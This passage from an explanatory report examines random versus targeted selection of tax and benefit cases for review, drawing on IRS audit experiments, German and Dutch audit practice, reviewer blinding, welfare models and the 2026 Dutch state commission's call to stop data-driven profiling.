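Ao and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed number of audits, concentrating them where the scores are least reliable gives the most precise estimate. In simulations, this approach cost about half as much in total as auditing at a uniform rate. In a test on customer support tickets, their method chose the best model in all 40 trials and reduced audit costs by 90%. But choosing between a few systems is easier than counting errors, since the manager can stop auditing as soon as one system is clearly ahead.

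### An experiment with US tax audits

Henderson and colleagues tested mixed designs on data from the IRS's random audits for 2006 to 2014, with 500 pieces of information from each return. Like Elzayn and colleagues, they used random audits to simulate other ways of choosing which returns to audit.

In each simulated year, a program could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns. It learned the results a year later, retrained its model and estimated the average amount of tax that all taxpayers had underreported. The first two years' audits were random, to give the model something to learn from. The researchers ran each method 20 times on different subsets of the data. The main methods were:

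- Greedy selection always audits the returns with the highest predicted adjustments.
- Optimistic selection also favours returns for which the model's predictions are uncertain.
- Epsilon-greedy selection audits a fixed share of returns at random and otherwise picks the highest predictions.
- Adaptive Bin Sampling, the researchers' own method, groups returns with similar predictions. It draws a group, with better odds for groups with higher predictions, and then a random return from that group.

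Adaptive Bin Sampling has one setting for how strongly it favours returns with high predictions and another that guarantees each group of returns a minimum chance of selection. Because every return's chance of selection is known, an agency can estimate underreporting with inverse probability weighting. Greedy and optimistic selection don't allow this, so the agency has to average the model's predictions for all returns instead. With epsilon-greedy selection, it can base the estimate on either the model or the random audits alone.

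In the table, bias is the average error across repeated runs, and spread is the standard deviation of the estimates, both as a percentage of the true value. The last column gives the share of audits that changed the tax by less than $200.

| Method | Revenue | Bias | Spread | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Optimistic | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
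| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from random audits only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, highest revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, less spread | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

When 10% of the audits were random, about 60 a year, the bias fell from 16.4% to 6.1%. Revenue fell by about 5%, which was within the statistical uncertainty. Estimates from random audits alone are unbiased in theory, so their 4.3% bias reflects the small number of audits.

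Henderson and colleagues prefer Adaptive Bin Sampling because government estimates often have to be unbiased. Federal guidelines from 2018 required statistically valid estimates of improper payments, although later versions gave agencies more discretion. But an unbiased method can still be far off in any one year. The typical error, calculated as the square root of squared bias plus squared spread, is about 25% for the second version of Adaptive Bin Sampling and 10% for epsilon-greedy selection with the model's estimate. An agency that needs one good figure this year might reasonably choose epsilon-greedy selection. The case for the unbiased method is stronger over many years, because chance errors tend to average out, while the agency can't measure a lasting bias without a random sample.

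The experiment probably makes greedy selection look better than it would in practice. Many of the returns it picked could equally have come from a random draw, so it explored by accident. The researchers attribute this partly to the model's errors and yearly changes in the population, and warn that accidental exploration may not be enough in a larger population. The simulated agency also audited up to 6% of returns, about ten times the actual US rate.

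### What the IRS did next

The IRS later changed its own random audits in a similar way. For tax year 2019, it drew 4,000 returns by its traditional method and 4,000 with the help of AI models that predict the risk and size of underreporting, according to *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

The agency selected the AI-assisted half in two steps. It first grouped returns by how much an audit might reveal about new or recently unseen kinds of error, and drew 1,500 at random from within the groups, giving every return a chance of selection. It then picked 2,500 of the remaining returns that were likely to yield a large change in tax. The design resembles the split between 400 random and 1,600 targeted reviews, but with a larger random share.

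The IRS adopted the new design without first comparing the two halves. It dropped the traditional method after tax year 2019, although it did not expect the full results for that year until late 2024 or later. For 2020 it drew only the 1,500 random returns, and for 2021 it drew both parts again.

The change also cut the sample from between 12,500 and 14,200 returns a year in 2007 to 2014 to only about 4,000 in most years from 2017. Officials told GAO that this would make the estimate of unpaid tax less certain. The old sample included more than 2,500 claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit each year, and the new one has fewer than 500. If 20% of such claims were wrong, the margin of error for that rate would grow from about 1.6 percentage points to at least 3.5, before allowing for unequal weights. The IRS is looking for ways to add data from its ordinary audits, but this would bring selective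 labels into the estimate unless it can correct for how it chose which returns to audit.

The status page for GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that by October 2024 the IRS had a plan for evaluating the new design, though one part was still missing. By August 2025 the IRS had also documented how its models work. But in May 2025 officials had paused work on a procedure for validating the models because of other priorities. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the research unit responsible for the models then lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full-time or part-time.

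The IRS has introduced models for its ordinary audits that are trained on current tax returns, without any audit results, to flag unusual combinations of figures. This avoids the feedback loop, but the models may flag unusual returns that are correct and miss mistakes that are common. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that the IRS had no process for checking whether these models did better than the old methods. It recommended using audit results to improve the models, and the IRS agreed. The feedback loop could return if those results come only from cases the models selected.

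### What the validation cases could have measured

Staff at the Dutch benefits agency Toeslagen proposed a mixed design in their 2018 memo, with 150 lower-risk childcare cases and 300 lower-risk rent cases a month. If the agency had drawn these cases at random and 5% of the lower-risk applications of each type had been wrong, the monthly samples would have contained, on average, 7.5 wrong childcare applications and 15 wrong rent applications.

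| | Childcare benefit, 150 a month | Rent benefit, 300 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 95% margin after one month | ±3.5 points | ±2.5 points |
| 95% margin after one year | ±1.0 point | ±0.7 points |
| Chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 in 200 applications within a month | 53% | 78% |
| Chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 applications within a year | 83% | 97% |

A year's results would have shown clearly whether the model was missing many errors, though one month's would have been too rough to act on. The agency ran the model for another 14 months after the memo, so it had enough time to find out.

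The sample would have been much less useful for detecting discrimination. Only 4% of childcare benefit recipients did not have Dutch nationality. If their share of the lower-risk applications was the same, a year's sample would have included about 72 of their applications, giving an estimate for this group with a margin of error of about 5 points. Reserving about 40 of the 150 monthly cases for the group would have reduced that margin to about 2 points after a year. However, the agency would have needed a legal basis for selecting people by nationality, even for a test.

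All these figures also assume that reviewers would have established the facts instead of rejecting every claim with missing documents.

### Random samples at the Dutch tax authority

The tax authority to which Toeslagen belonged already used random cases to train other models. In September 2019, members of parliament asked the state secretary for finance how the authority updated its risk models for tax returns. The state secretary replied that November that it could in principle train on any return it had checked, but that random checks were especially important because they showed whether a model still contained all the relevant factors and helped it pick up changes in how people filled in their returns (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, 2019). For each return used in training, the authority recorded whether an official had corrected it and whether it had come from a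 random draw or a risk model. An agency needs this information for weighting.

The reply did not specify how much of the training data was random. Van der Linden, who teaches at Tilburg University and advises the tax authority, concluded from an official audit in *Risicoprofilering via nieuwe technologieën* that random cases seemed to make up most of it. Van der Linden adds that machine learning assumes that new cases resemble old ones. This is often untrue in tax, because laws and court rulings keep changing what counts as an error. Many public bodies also lack a steady flow of new data, so their models adapt late. A continuous random sample would shorten that delay.

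Random cases can also suggest new targeting rules. The authority's sample of private taxpayers showed that some people struggle with the deductions for a home in the year they buy it, and the authority now includes such deductions in its selection rules.

But a random sample does not fix a model that is trained to predict the wrong outcome. At the time, the authority's income tax models learned to predict only corrections that brought in more tax. Even with training data from a perfect random sample, they would have given no priority to people who had paid too much.

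### Germany's legal requirement

German law makes random selection a condition of using automated risk systems for tax. The rules on fully automated tax assessment took effect on 1 January 2017, as *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* notes. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code allows tax authorities to use risk management systems to decide which returns need further checks, and sets four minimum requirements:

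- The system must select a sufficient number of cases at random for comprehensive review by officials.
- Officials must review the cases that the system picks out.
- Officials must be able to choose cases for comprehensive review themselves.
- The authorities must regularly check whether the system meets its objectives.

The law does not define a sufficient number. The German state of Rhineland-Palatinate originally set it at 3% of income tax cases. From the 2018 tax year, it lowered the rate to 2%, the figure used in the other states. With more than 1.3 million assessments a year, 2% gives about 26,000 random cases. If the error rate were 5%, the margin of error in estimating it would be below 0.3 percentage points.

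Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020) describes problems with the reviews themselves. The state's audit court examined 488 randomly selected assessments from four tax offices and found faults in the handling of 293 of them (60%), including wrong results and failures to establish the facts. On balance, the offices had set the tax more than €175,000 too low.

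Officials normally check only the points in a return that the risk system flags. They are supposed to check random cases in full, but the auditors saw no difference in thoroughness between random and flagged cases. Officials had tried to establish the facts in only one random case in five. Even when a claim looked doubtful, they often skipped simple checks, such as verifying the distance between home and work. Audit courts in Bavaria and Berlin had reported similar problems.

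These shortcomings affected more than the 488 taxpayers, because federal and state working groups rely mainly on random cases when they decide how to change the risk rules. If officials miss errors in those cases, the groups will underestimate how many errors the system misses. The tax offices had also recorded the taxpayer's original figures incorrectly in almost 40% of all the cases examined, which makes it harder to see what an official changed.

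The state tax office replied that officials had handled most of these cases before it trained them in the new rules, and had been making more corrections since. The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz still wanted written standards requiring officials to request the necessary documents, ignore minimum amounts, explain their reasoning and not accept a figure merely because it seems plausible. It also thought that the agency's analyses relied too much on the average amount of extra tax, which is little help in identifying what went wrong in each case.

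### Mixing the files

Mistakes in reviewing random cases matter more than mistakes in reviewing flagged ones. In the example at the start of this section, an official who overlooks an error lowers the estimated total number of errors by 1 if the case was flagged and by 246 if it was randomly selected. If officials found only 10 of the 21 errors in the random sample, the estimate would fall from about 6,170 to 3,460.

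Errors are also easiest to overlook in random cases. In the example, 63% of the flagged cases contain an error but only about 5% of the random ones do. In experiments on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Reading a benefits file is a different task, but an official who has found no errors in the last 30 files may well read the next one less carefully.

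An agency can reduce this effect by mixing random and flagged cases in the same queue, with the same forms and instructions and no risk scores. Reviewers would then find errors in about half the files and have no reason to check any particular file less carefully. Mixing can also reduce the opposite bias, a tendency to find fault with flagged cases, which Toeslagen's instructions to reviewers encouraged.

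Mixing will not help if the normal review is superficial. In Rhineland-Palatinate, auditors complained that officials treated random cases like all the others. Every file in the mixed queue has to get the full review. If this is too expensive for 1,600 flagged cases, the agency could fully review the 400 random cases together with 400 randomly chosen flagged ones, and give the other 1,200 a narrower check.

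Reviewers may still recognise flagged cases from their contents, such as a very large claim. To test this, the agency can ask them to guess how it selected each file. If half the queue is random and half is flagged, and reviewers guess correctly much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

Hiding the reason for selection also takes up reviewers' time. Dutch tax inspectors hardly used one model for business owners' returns because it did not show them which part of a return was risky. The state secretary told the Tweede Kamer that the tax authority was working on giving inspectors more detail. If an agency reveals the reason only after a reviewer's first judgement, it should record that judgement separately from the one made afterwards.

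### Second reviews

Having a second official review the same cases independently shows how many errors a single reviewer misses. Suppose the first official finds 21 errors in the 400 random cases and the second finds 20, with 15 errors on both lists. The second official found 15 of the first official's 21 errors, or 71%. If the second official also found 71% of all the errors in the sample, the total is 20 ÷ 0.71, or about 28. Together the two officials found 26 and missed about 2. With 28 errors in the sample, the estimated number of errors in all 100,000 decisions rises from 6,170 to about 7,900.

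The calculation assumes that the two officials miss errors independently and that every error they record is real. If some errors are hard for everyone to spot, both officials will tend to miss them and the estimate will be too low.

The IRS corrects for the same problem in a more elaborate way, using differences between auditors to estimate what they fail to detect. For 2014 to 2016, this raised the estimate of tax that individuals underreported from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, according to GAO. Almost half of the final figure is therefore tax from errors that no auditor found, even though these audits are among the most thorough the agency does. IRS officials acknowledged that the correction is too low if all auditors overlook the same kind of error, and may be too high if some auditors report errors that are not there.

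A small IRS trial suggests that auditors' backgrounds affect what they notice. A team that normally carried out random audits and a team that specialised in very wealthy taxpayers independently reviewed the same returns from people with incomes above $30 million. The teams generally identified different issues. For unusual cases, an agency may therefore learn more from a second reviewer with different expertise than from one with the same training.

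Second reviews are expensive, and the IRS says it cannot audit the same taxpayer twice. An agency can limit the cost by repeating only a random sample of reviews and working from the existing file. The sample should include cases in which the first official found no errors, because checking only recorded errors would reveal false accusations but not missed errors.

The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz recommended a cheaper safeguard, in which a team leader signs off each random case. Some other German states already involved team leaders or quality control units. The state tax office rejected the recommendation because it did not fit a national plan for sign-off rules. A sign-off can catch an incomplete review, but a team leader who sees the first official's conclusion is not judging the case independently. Agencies therefore can't use sign-offs to estimate how many errors officials miss.

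### Keeping the random cases separate

Reviewers should not know which cases were selected at random, but the agency has to record this. For every case, it should store how it selected the case, the chance of selection at the time, and the risk score, even if the score played no part. Without the chance of selection, nobody can calculate the weights later.

Staff who manage the queue should not be able to swap a random case for one that looks more promising, or drop it because it looks safe. If they have to cancel a review, for example because the claimant has died, they should record the reason and still count the case as drawn. The agency can then check whether cancelled cases differ from the rest.

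A randomly selected case may also have a high risk score or be the subject of a tip-off. In the mixed example, the random sample can't include the highest-scoring cases, because officials review the top 1,600 separately and draw the sample from the rest. If a sampled case is the subject of a tip-off, the agency should keep it in the sample rather than replace it. Otherwise the sample would leave out cases that other officials have reason to doubt, and the estimate would be too low.

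An agency should also set aside some of its random cases for testing, because a model can appear more accurate than it is when tested on cases it was trained on. If the agency trains the next model on 200 of the 400 random cases and tests it on the other 200, the test is fair but rests on only about 10 errors. The agency can then swap the two halves and repeat the test, which gives a result based on all 21 errors, or it can wait until the following year and test the model on a new sample before using that sample for training.

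## Who should bear the burden of being checked

When the agency in world B reviews 400 decisions at random, it finds 21 errors. The other 379 people received correct decisions, but an official still goes through their affairs. The agency can use statistics to work out how precise an estimate 400 reviews will give, but not to decide whether it is fair to check those 379 people, or whether it would be fairer to check only people who resemble those who made errors in the past.

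### People whose claims are correct

The best argument for targeting is that it troubles fewer people who have done nothing wrong. The table shows the results of 2,000 reviews in world B.

| | Errors corrected | Correct decisions checked | Correct decisions checked per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All targeted | 1,200 | 800 | 0.7 |
| 1,600 targeted, 400 random | 1,021 | 979 | 1.0 |
| All random | 122 | 1,878 | 15 |

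In world A, where fewer decisions are wrong, purely random review would check 44 correct decisions for every wrong one. Random checks become harder to justify to the people who undergo them as an agency's decisions improve.

The legal scholar Lawsky criticised US random tax audits in 2008. Henderson and colleagues cite this work for the objections that random audits burden compliant taxpayers and neglect areas where the tax agency already knows that people underreport. The first objection is especially strong in the United States because taxpayers whom nobody suspects get the most thorough examination.

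Random checks also take up staff time. A childcare benefit review at Toeslagen took more than seven hours, so 400 of them would occupy nearly two officials for a year.

Defenders of random review can reply that targeting also burdens innocent people. The 800 people with correct decisions in the first row have done no more to deserve a check than anyone else, and were selected because they resemble people whose decisions were wrong. The mixed design adds 179 people to the 800, but it lets the agency learn how many errors it misses and may reveal a fault that affects 1,500 others.

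Random review resembles jury service, which also takes up the time of people chosen by lot for a public purpose. Courts often pay jurors, and an agency could pay the people whose cases it draws. At €50 each, 400 payments would cost €20,000. A separate office would have to make the payments so that reviewers don't find out which cases were chosen at random.

### Putting a value on a check

*Optimal Tax Audits Using Predictions* (Caspi, Goldin and colleagues, 2024) tries to weigh these costs and benefits together by working out how a government should choose audits to maximise social welfare. It considers the effects of auditing a group slightly more often. The people audited lose any extra tax and penalties, as well as the time and money they spend on the audit. The government gains the tax and penalties but has to pay for the audit. Other people in the group may report more honestly because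 their own risk of being audited has gone up.

In simplified form, the net benefit of one more audit is R − C + D − w(R + H). R is the money recovered, C is the government's cost, D is the extra tax other people pay because the risk of an audit is higher, and H is the cost to the person audited. The weight w is the value society places on a euro in that person's hands, compared with a euro in the treasury.

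Suppose an audit recovers €200 on average, costs the government €150, leads others to pay €100 more, and costs the person €50. The government gains €150 and the person loses €250. If w is 0.5, as it might be for someone wealthy, the net benefit is €25. If w is 2, as it might be for someone poor, the net loss is €350. If w is 1, the recovered money cancels out because the person loses what the government gains, so the audit is worthwhile only if deterrence is worth more than the costs to the government and the person.

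The formula can also support reviews that lose the government money. If a review costing €150 finds that a family is owed €600, the treasury is €750 worse off and the family is €550 better off after its own costs. The review is worthwhile if a euro counts at least about 1.4 times as much for the family as for the treasury. Data cannot determine this weight, w. Caspi and colleagues add that society might care more about the costs to people who comply than about those to people who don't, which would favour accurate targeting.

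In their model, the government still picks at random among taxpayers who look the same to it. But it can set very different audit rates for people who look different, including 0% and 100%. Better information raises welfare to the extent that it explains who is worth auditing.

The model's weak point is its assumption that the government already knows how misreporting is distributed among people with a given set of characteristics. An agency that reviews only flagged cases can't calculate R for anyone below its threshold, so it would need some random reviews before it could apply the formula.

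### The same chance for everyone

People who prefer random selection care about how the burden is spread as well as its total size. If an agency checks 2% of claimants at random each year, a person who claims for ten years has an 18% chance of at least one check and about a 1 in 1,200 chance of three or more. Under targeting, someone whose circumstances stay the same may reach the threshold for review every year. If several agencies use similar profiles, they may all pick the same person.

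Being selected at random also implies no suspicion. The agency can truthfully tell people that it knows nothing against them, and nobody has to wonder whether they were chosen because of their surname or address.

Even when everyone has the same chance of being checked, the burden is unequal. A three-month delay that inconveniences a family with savings is a crisis for a family without them. The draw also includes only people who deal with the agency, so a government that randomly checks 2% of welfare claims and 0.5% of tax returns has still decided to watch poor people more closely.

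Supporters of targeting can also appeal to equality, since equal treatment means treating like cases alike. They would argue that a claim with a 60% chance of error is not like a claim with a 1% chance, so the agency has a reason to treat them differently. This argument is persuasive if the risk scores are accurate for every group and are based on things that people can reasonably be asked to explain, such as a deduction that doesn't match their income. It is much less persuasive if a score rises because of someone's age or neighbourhood.

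Random selection also has a practical advantage because an agency can publish exactly how it works without helping anyone avoid review. If people learn that officials review every claim above €10,000, some will claim €9,900. Agencies therefore keep their risk profiles secret, as the Dutch state did with SyRI.

But people can work out that the odds of review are low. Suppose someone considering a false claim cares only about money and, if caught, would have to repay the amount claimed and pay a fine. At a 2% chance of review, the fine would have to exceed 49 times that amount for cheating to lose money on average. In the mixed design, an unflagged claim has a 1 in 246 chance of review, so the fine would have to exceed 245 times the amount. No welfare agency could impose such fines. Random checks at these rates can deter only people who overestimate the risk or fear being caught for reasons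 other than money.

### Harcourt's argument from deterrence

Harcourt also argues that targeting people by profile can weaken deterrence overall and increase the total number of offences. When police concentrate on one group, its members may offend less because they are more likely to be caught, but everyone else may offend more because they are less likely to be. If the profiled group responds less strongly to the risk of being caught than others do, the increase can exceed the reduction.

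In an invented example, a benefits agency has 20,000 claimants in group A and 80,000 in group B, and checks 2% of each. It then moves 800 checks from B to A, where false claims are more common. Each percentage point added to a group's check rate lowers its rate of false claims by 0.25 points in group A and 0.5 points in group B, and each point removed raises it by the same amount.

| | Same rate for both | More checks on group A |
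|---|---|---|
| Checks, group A | 400 (2%) | 1,200 (6%) |
| Checks, group B | 1,600 (2%) | 800 (1%) |
| False claims, group A | 2,000 (10%) | 1,800 (9%) |
| False claims, group B | 3,200 (4%) | 3,600 (4.5%) |
| All false claims | 5,200 | 5,400 |
| False claims found | 104 | 144 |

The change leads to 200 more false claims, and the agency catches only 40 of them. It still looks like a success because the hit rate rises from 5.2% to 7.2%. Each check the agency moves from group B to group A prevents a quarter of a false claim in A and permits half of one in B. This result does not depend on the sizes of the groups or their original rates of false claims.

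The objection to Harcourt's argument is that nobody has measured these responses. If group A is instead the more responsive one, the same move reduces false claims from 5,200 to 5,000. People in severe need may be less responsive because they have little choice but to take the risk, or more responsive because they are more afraid of losing the benefit. Harcourt's argument therefore proves that a higher hit rate does not guarantee fewer offences, but it doesn't show that targeting increases them in any actual programme.

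People can also respond only to risks they know about, so a claimant in group B who has never heard of the profile won't feel any safer. The risk of a check does little to prevent honest mistakes, so where they are the main problem, clearer forms would do more good than either kind of selection.

Field research has concentrated on the narrower question of what audited taxpayers report in later years. Caspi and colleagues cite four such studies, published between 2018 and 2023. Random audits suit this research because the people selected should otherwise resemble those who were not. In one version of Caspi and colleagues' model, audits deter people because they know the government has gained information about their future tax. Since this deterrence follows a check, even a large effect would not settle Harcourt's argument, which depends on how people behave when they have not been checked and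 are guessing at their chances.

An agency could test the argument directly. It could write to randomly chosen members of each group that it will check 10% of them next year, and tell the rest that the rate is 2%. Within each group, the difference between what these two sets of people report would show how strongly the group responds, provided that the agency checks them at the rates it announced.

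### What a check does to people

How much random review burdens innocent people depends on how officials carry it out. The table is based on the assumptions that answering a letter takes two hours and that the benefit is €800 a month.

| What the agency does in the 400 random cases | Cost to the 379 people with correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Compares the file with records it already holds | None of their time |
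| Asks for documents and keeps paying | 758 hours |
| Asks for documents and stops paying for three months | 758 hours and €909,600 withheld |

Withholding the payment during a review, as Toeslagen did with new applicants, imposes by far the largest burden. It is also very hard to justify in a random sample, where the agency would hold back 18 correct payments for every wrong one. In the flagged group, six correct payments would wait for every ten wrong ones, so there is at least some case for suspending payments there. An agency that keeps paying during random reviews loses little money, since only 21 of the 400 payments are wrong, and it removes most of the objection to random selection, though the reviews still take staff time.

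A home visit can take less of the claimant's time than collecting documents, but it is far more intrusive, especially if the official inspects the bedroom. Agencies could reserve such visits for cases in which they have a specific reason for doubt.

Checking only the records will miss some errors, because they won't show a partner who has moved in or a job that nobody declared. An agency can still look for these errors without contacting everyone in the sample. Suppose officials can settle 300 of the 400 random cases from the records. They contact the other 100 people, plus 60 drawn at random from the 300. That makes 160 contacts instead of 400. The resulting estimate is less precise, since each error found among the 60 now stands for 5 × 246 = 1,230 decisions.

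Checking a case without telling the person can also harm them. The Hague District Court held that a SyRI risk report affected a person's private life even if no investigation followed. People who don't know about a check also can't point out errors in the records. The agency could write to them afterwards, explain that it chose their case at random, and tell them what it looked at.

### The State Commission's call to stop profiling

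On 7 May 2026 a Dutch state commission strongly favoured random selection. The government had set up the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism in 2022, partly because of the childcare benefits scandal, and had asked it for advice on profiling. In its interim report, *Principes voor profilering* (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, 2026), the commission called on the government to stop all current and planned data-driven profiling. It meant any selecting or sorting of people by characteristics or behaviour derived from data, whether by a simple points system or by machine learning.

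The commission judged profiling against three principles of good government, one of which is the rule of law. No general Dutch law regulates profiling, so each agency has to devise its own safeguards, which the commission thinks often fail. Its most recent example is OxRec, a formula that the probation service used about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. In February 2026 the justice inspectorate reported errors in the software, badly outdated data, and variables that could work against people with a migration background. The probation service had received warnings in 2020 about possible discrimination but stopped using OxRec only after the inspection.

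The commission also worries about feedback loops and what it calls cumulative discrimination, in which the same people repeatedly face extra checks. Each agency may reasonably find its own profile proportionate, but no agency adds up the checks that one person gets from all of them. A fairness test of a single model would not reveal this problem.

The commission objects on democratic grounds that agencies present profiling as a technical choice, although they are deciding to treat people differently without a concrete suspicion. The people affected seldom know about the profiling or have any say in it. By late March 2026, the public Algorithm Register listed 1,392 algorithms, of which agencies had classified only 38 as high-risk AI systems.

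The remaining principle is effective government. The commission found that agencies often justify profiling as efficient without showing that it works better than random samples. It also criticised them for counting the violations they catch rather than asking whether more people follow the rules, and cited Harcourt on how profiling may make compliance worse.

The commission recommends random checks or checking everyone as alternatives to profiling. It argues that these methods reduce the risk of discrimination, are easier to explain and help maintain trust. If the government still wants to profile people, it should first show that this is necessary and proportionate and that the profile does not discriminate, directly or indirectly. A central supervisor should test profiles in advance and monitor their cumulative effect. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud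 profiling, urges a halt* (2026) described the proposal as a temporary halt. The commission set no end date, but profiling could resume if its conditions were met.

The commission is right that agencies have seldom tested their profiles against random samples, but this does not mean that random selection finds as many errors. Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the subcommittee behind the report, went further in an interview with the University of Amsterdam, saying that research shows random sampling is at least as effective. DUO's lift of almost 11 contradicts this if effectiveness means finding misuse, although the claim is closer to true for Rotterdam's model. It could also be true for wider goals such as trust, which Ghebreab thinks agencies should count as well.

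Checking everyone is realistic when a computer can compare each claim with reliable records, or when the group is small. At seven hours per full childcare review, reviewing 100,000 decisions would keep roughly 450 officials busy for a year. Neither checking everyone nor selecting people by lot helps a parent whose benefit an official stops over a missing document. If Toeslagen had selected parents by lot but kept its rules, it would have treated a more representative group just as harshly.

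The recommendation also conflicts with the data protection authority's 2006 advice, which required agencies that linked files to carry out a risk analysis. An agency that switches to random checks may need a clear legal basis for examining people it does not suspect.

### The case for keeping risk selection

Agencies that use profiles defend them mainly by pointing to limited capacity. They argue that because they can't check everyone, they should use their staff where errors are most likely. DUO's numbers make this a serious argument. Agencies could add that they still have to select cases somehow, and that dropping a model doesn't necessarily lead to random selection. When Amsterdam dropped its model, it went back to selection by caseworkers, who have biases of their own.

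The disagreement has also divided a working group of members from government, research and civil society that is writing a Dutch technical standard for profiling algorithms. According to the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, they agreed on strict requirements, including a trial in practice and an independent audit before an agency uses a profile. They could not agree on profiles that indirectly disadvantage people of a particular ethnic origin. The majority holds that an agency could in theory have an objective justification for this. Amnesty International, Bits of Freedom and Controle Alt Delete hold that no such justification exists in practice for government risk profiling. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights is closer to the majority, but considers risk profiling lawful only if the agency makes the greatest possible effort to prevent discrimination.

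Carolus Grütters suggested a compromise to the commission, which mentions it in a footnote. The law would require random samples unless an agency can show that they are impossible and that its own method of selection does not discriminate. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Read literally, though, it would rule out nearly all targeting, because a random sample is almost always possible. The law would be easier to apply if it instead required the agency to show, using a random sample, that random checks would miss far more errors than its own method.

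The cabinet has been slow to take a position. In *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, Heerma (2026) told the senate on 10 July that the cabinet would respond to the profiling report together with the commission's final report of 8 June, which repeated the call to stop. The Ministerie van BZK's *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026* (2026) indicates that the response was still being planned in mid-October.

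Pieter Heerma, the interior minister, has meanwhile promoted another of the commission's ideas, a discrimination test in which public bodies examine their own procedures over four group sessions. Parliament wanted to make the test compulsory, but Heerma decided in May to keep it voluntary, arguing that it was too new and that an obligation could weaken it, according to DutchNews' *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission's push* (2026). About 40 bodies had used it in the previous six months, and the ministry will spend more than €4.3 million on promoting it by 2030. In September the commission's former vice-chair, Mirko Noordegraaf, told senators that agencies do change their procedures after the test but that it should be somewhat more binding, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Gesprek over tegengaan discriminatie en racisme* (2026). Group sessions may help officials notice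 a suspicious criterion in a profile, but they can't show how many errors the profile misses or whether it finds more than a random draw would.
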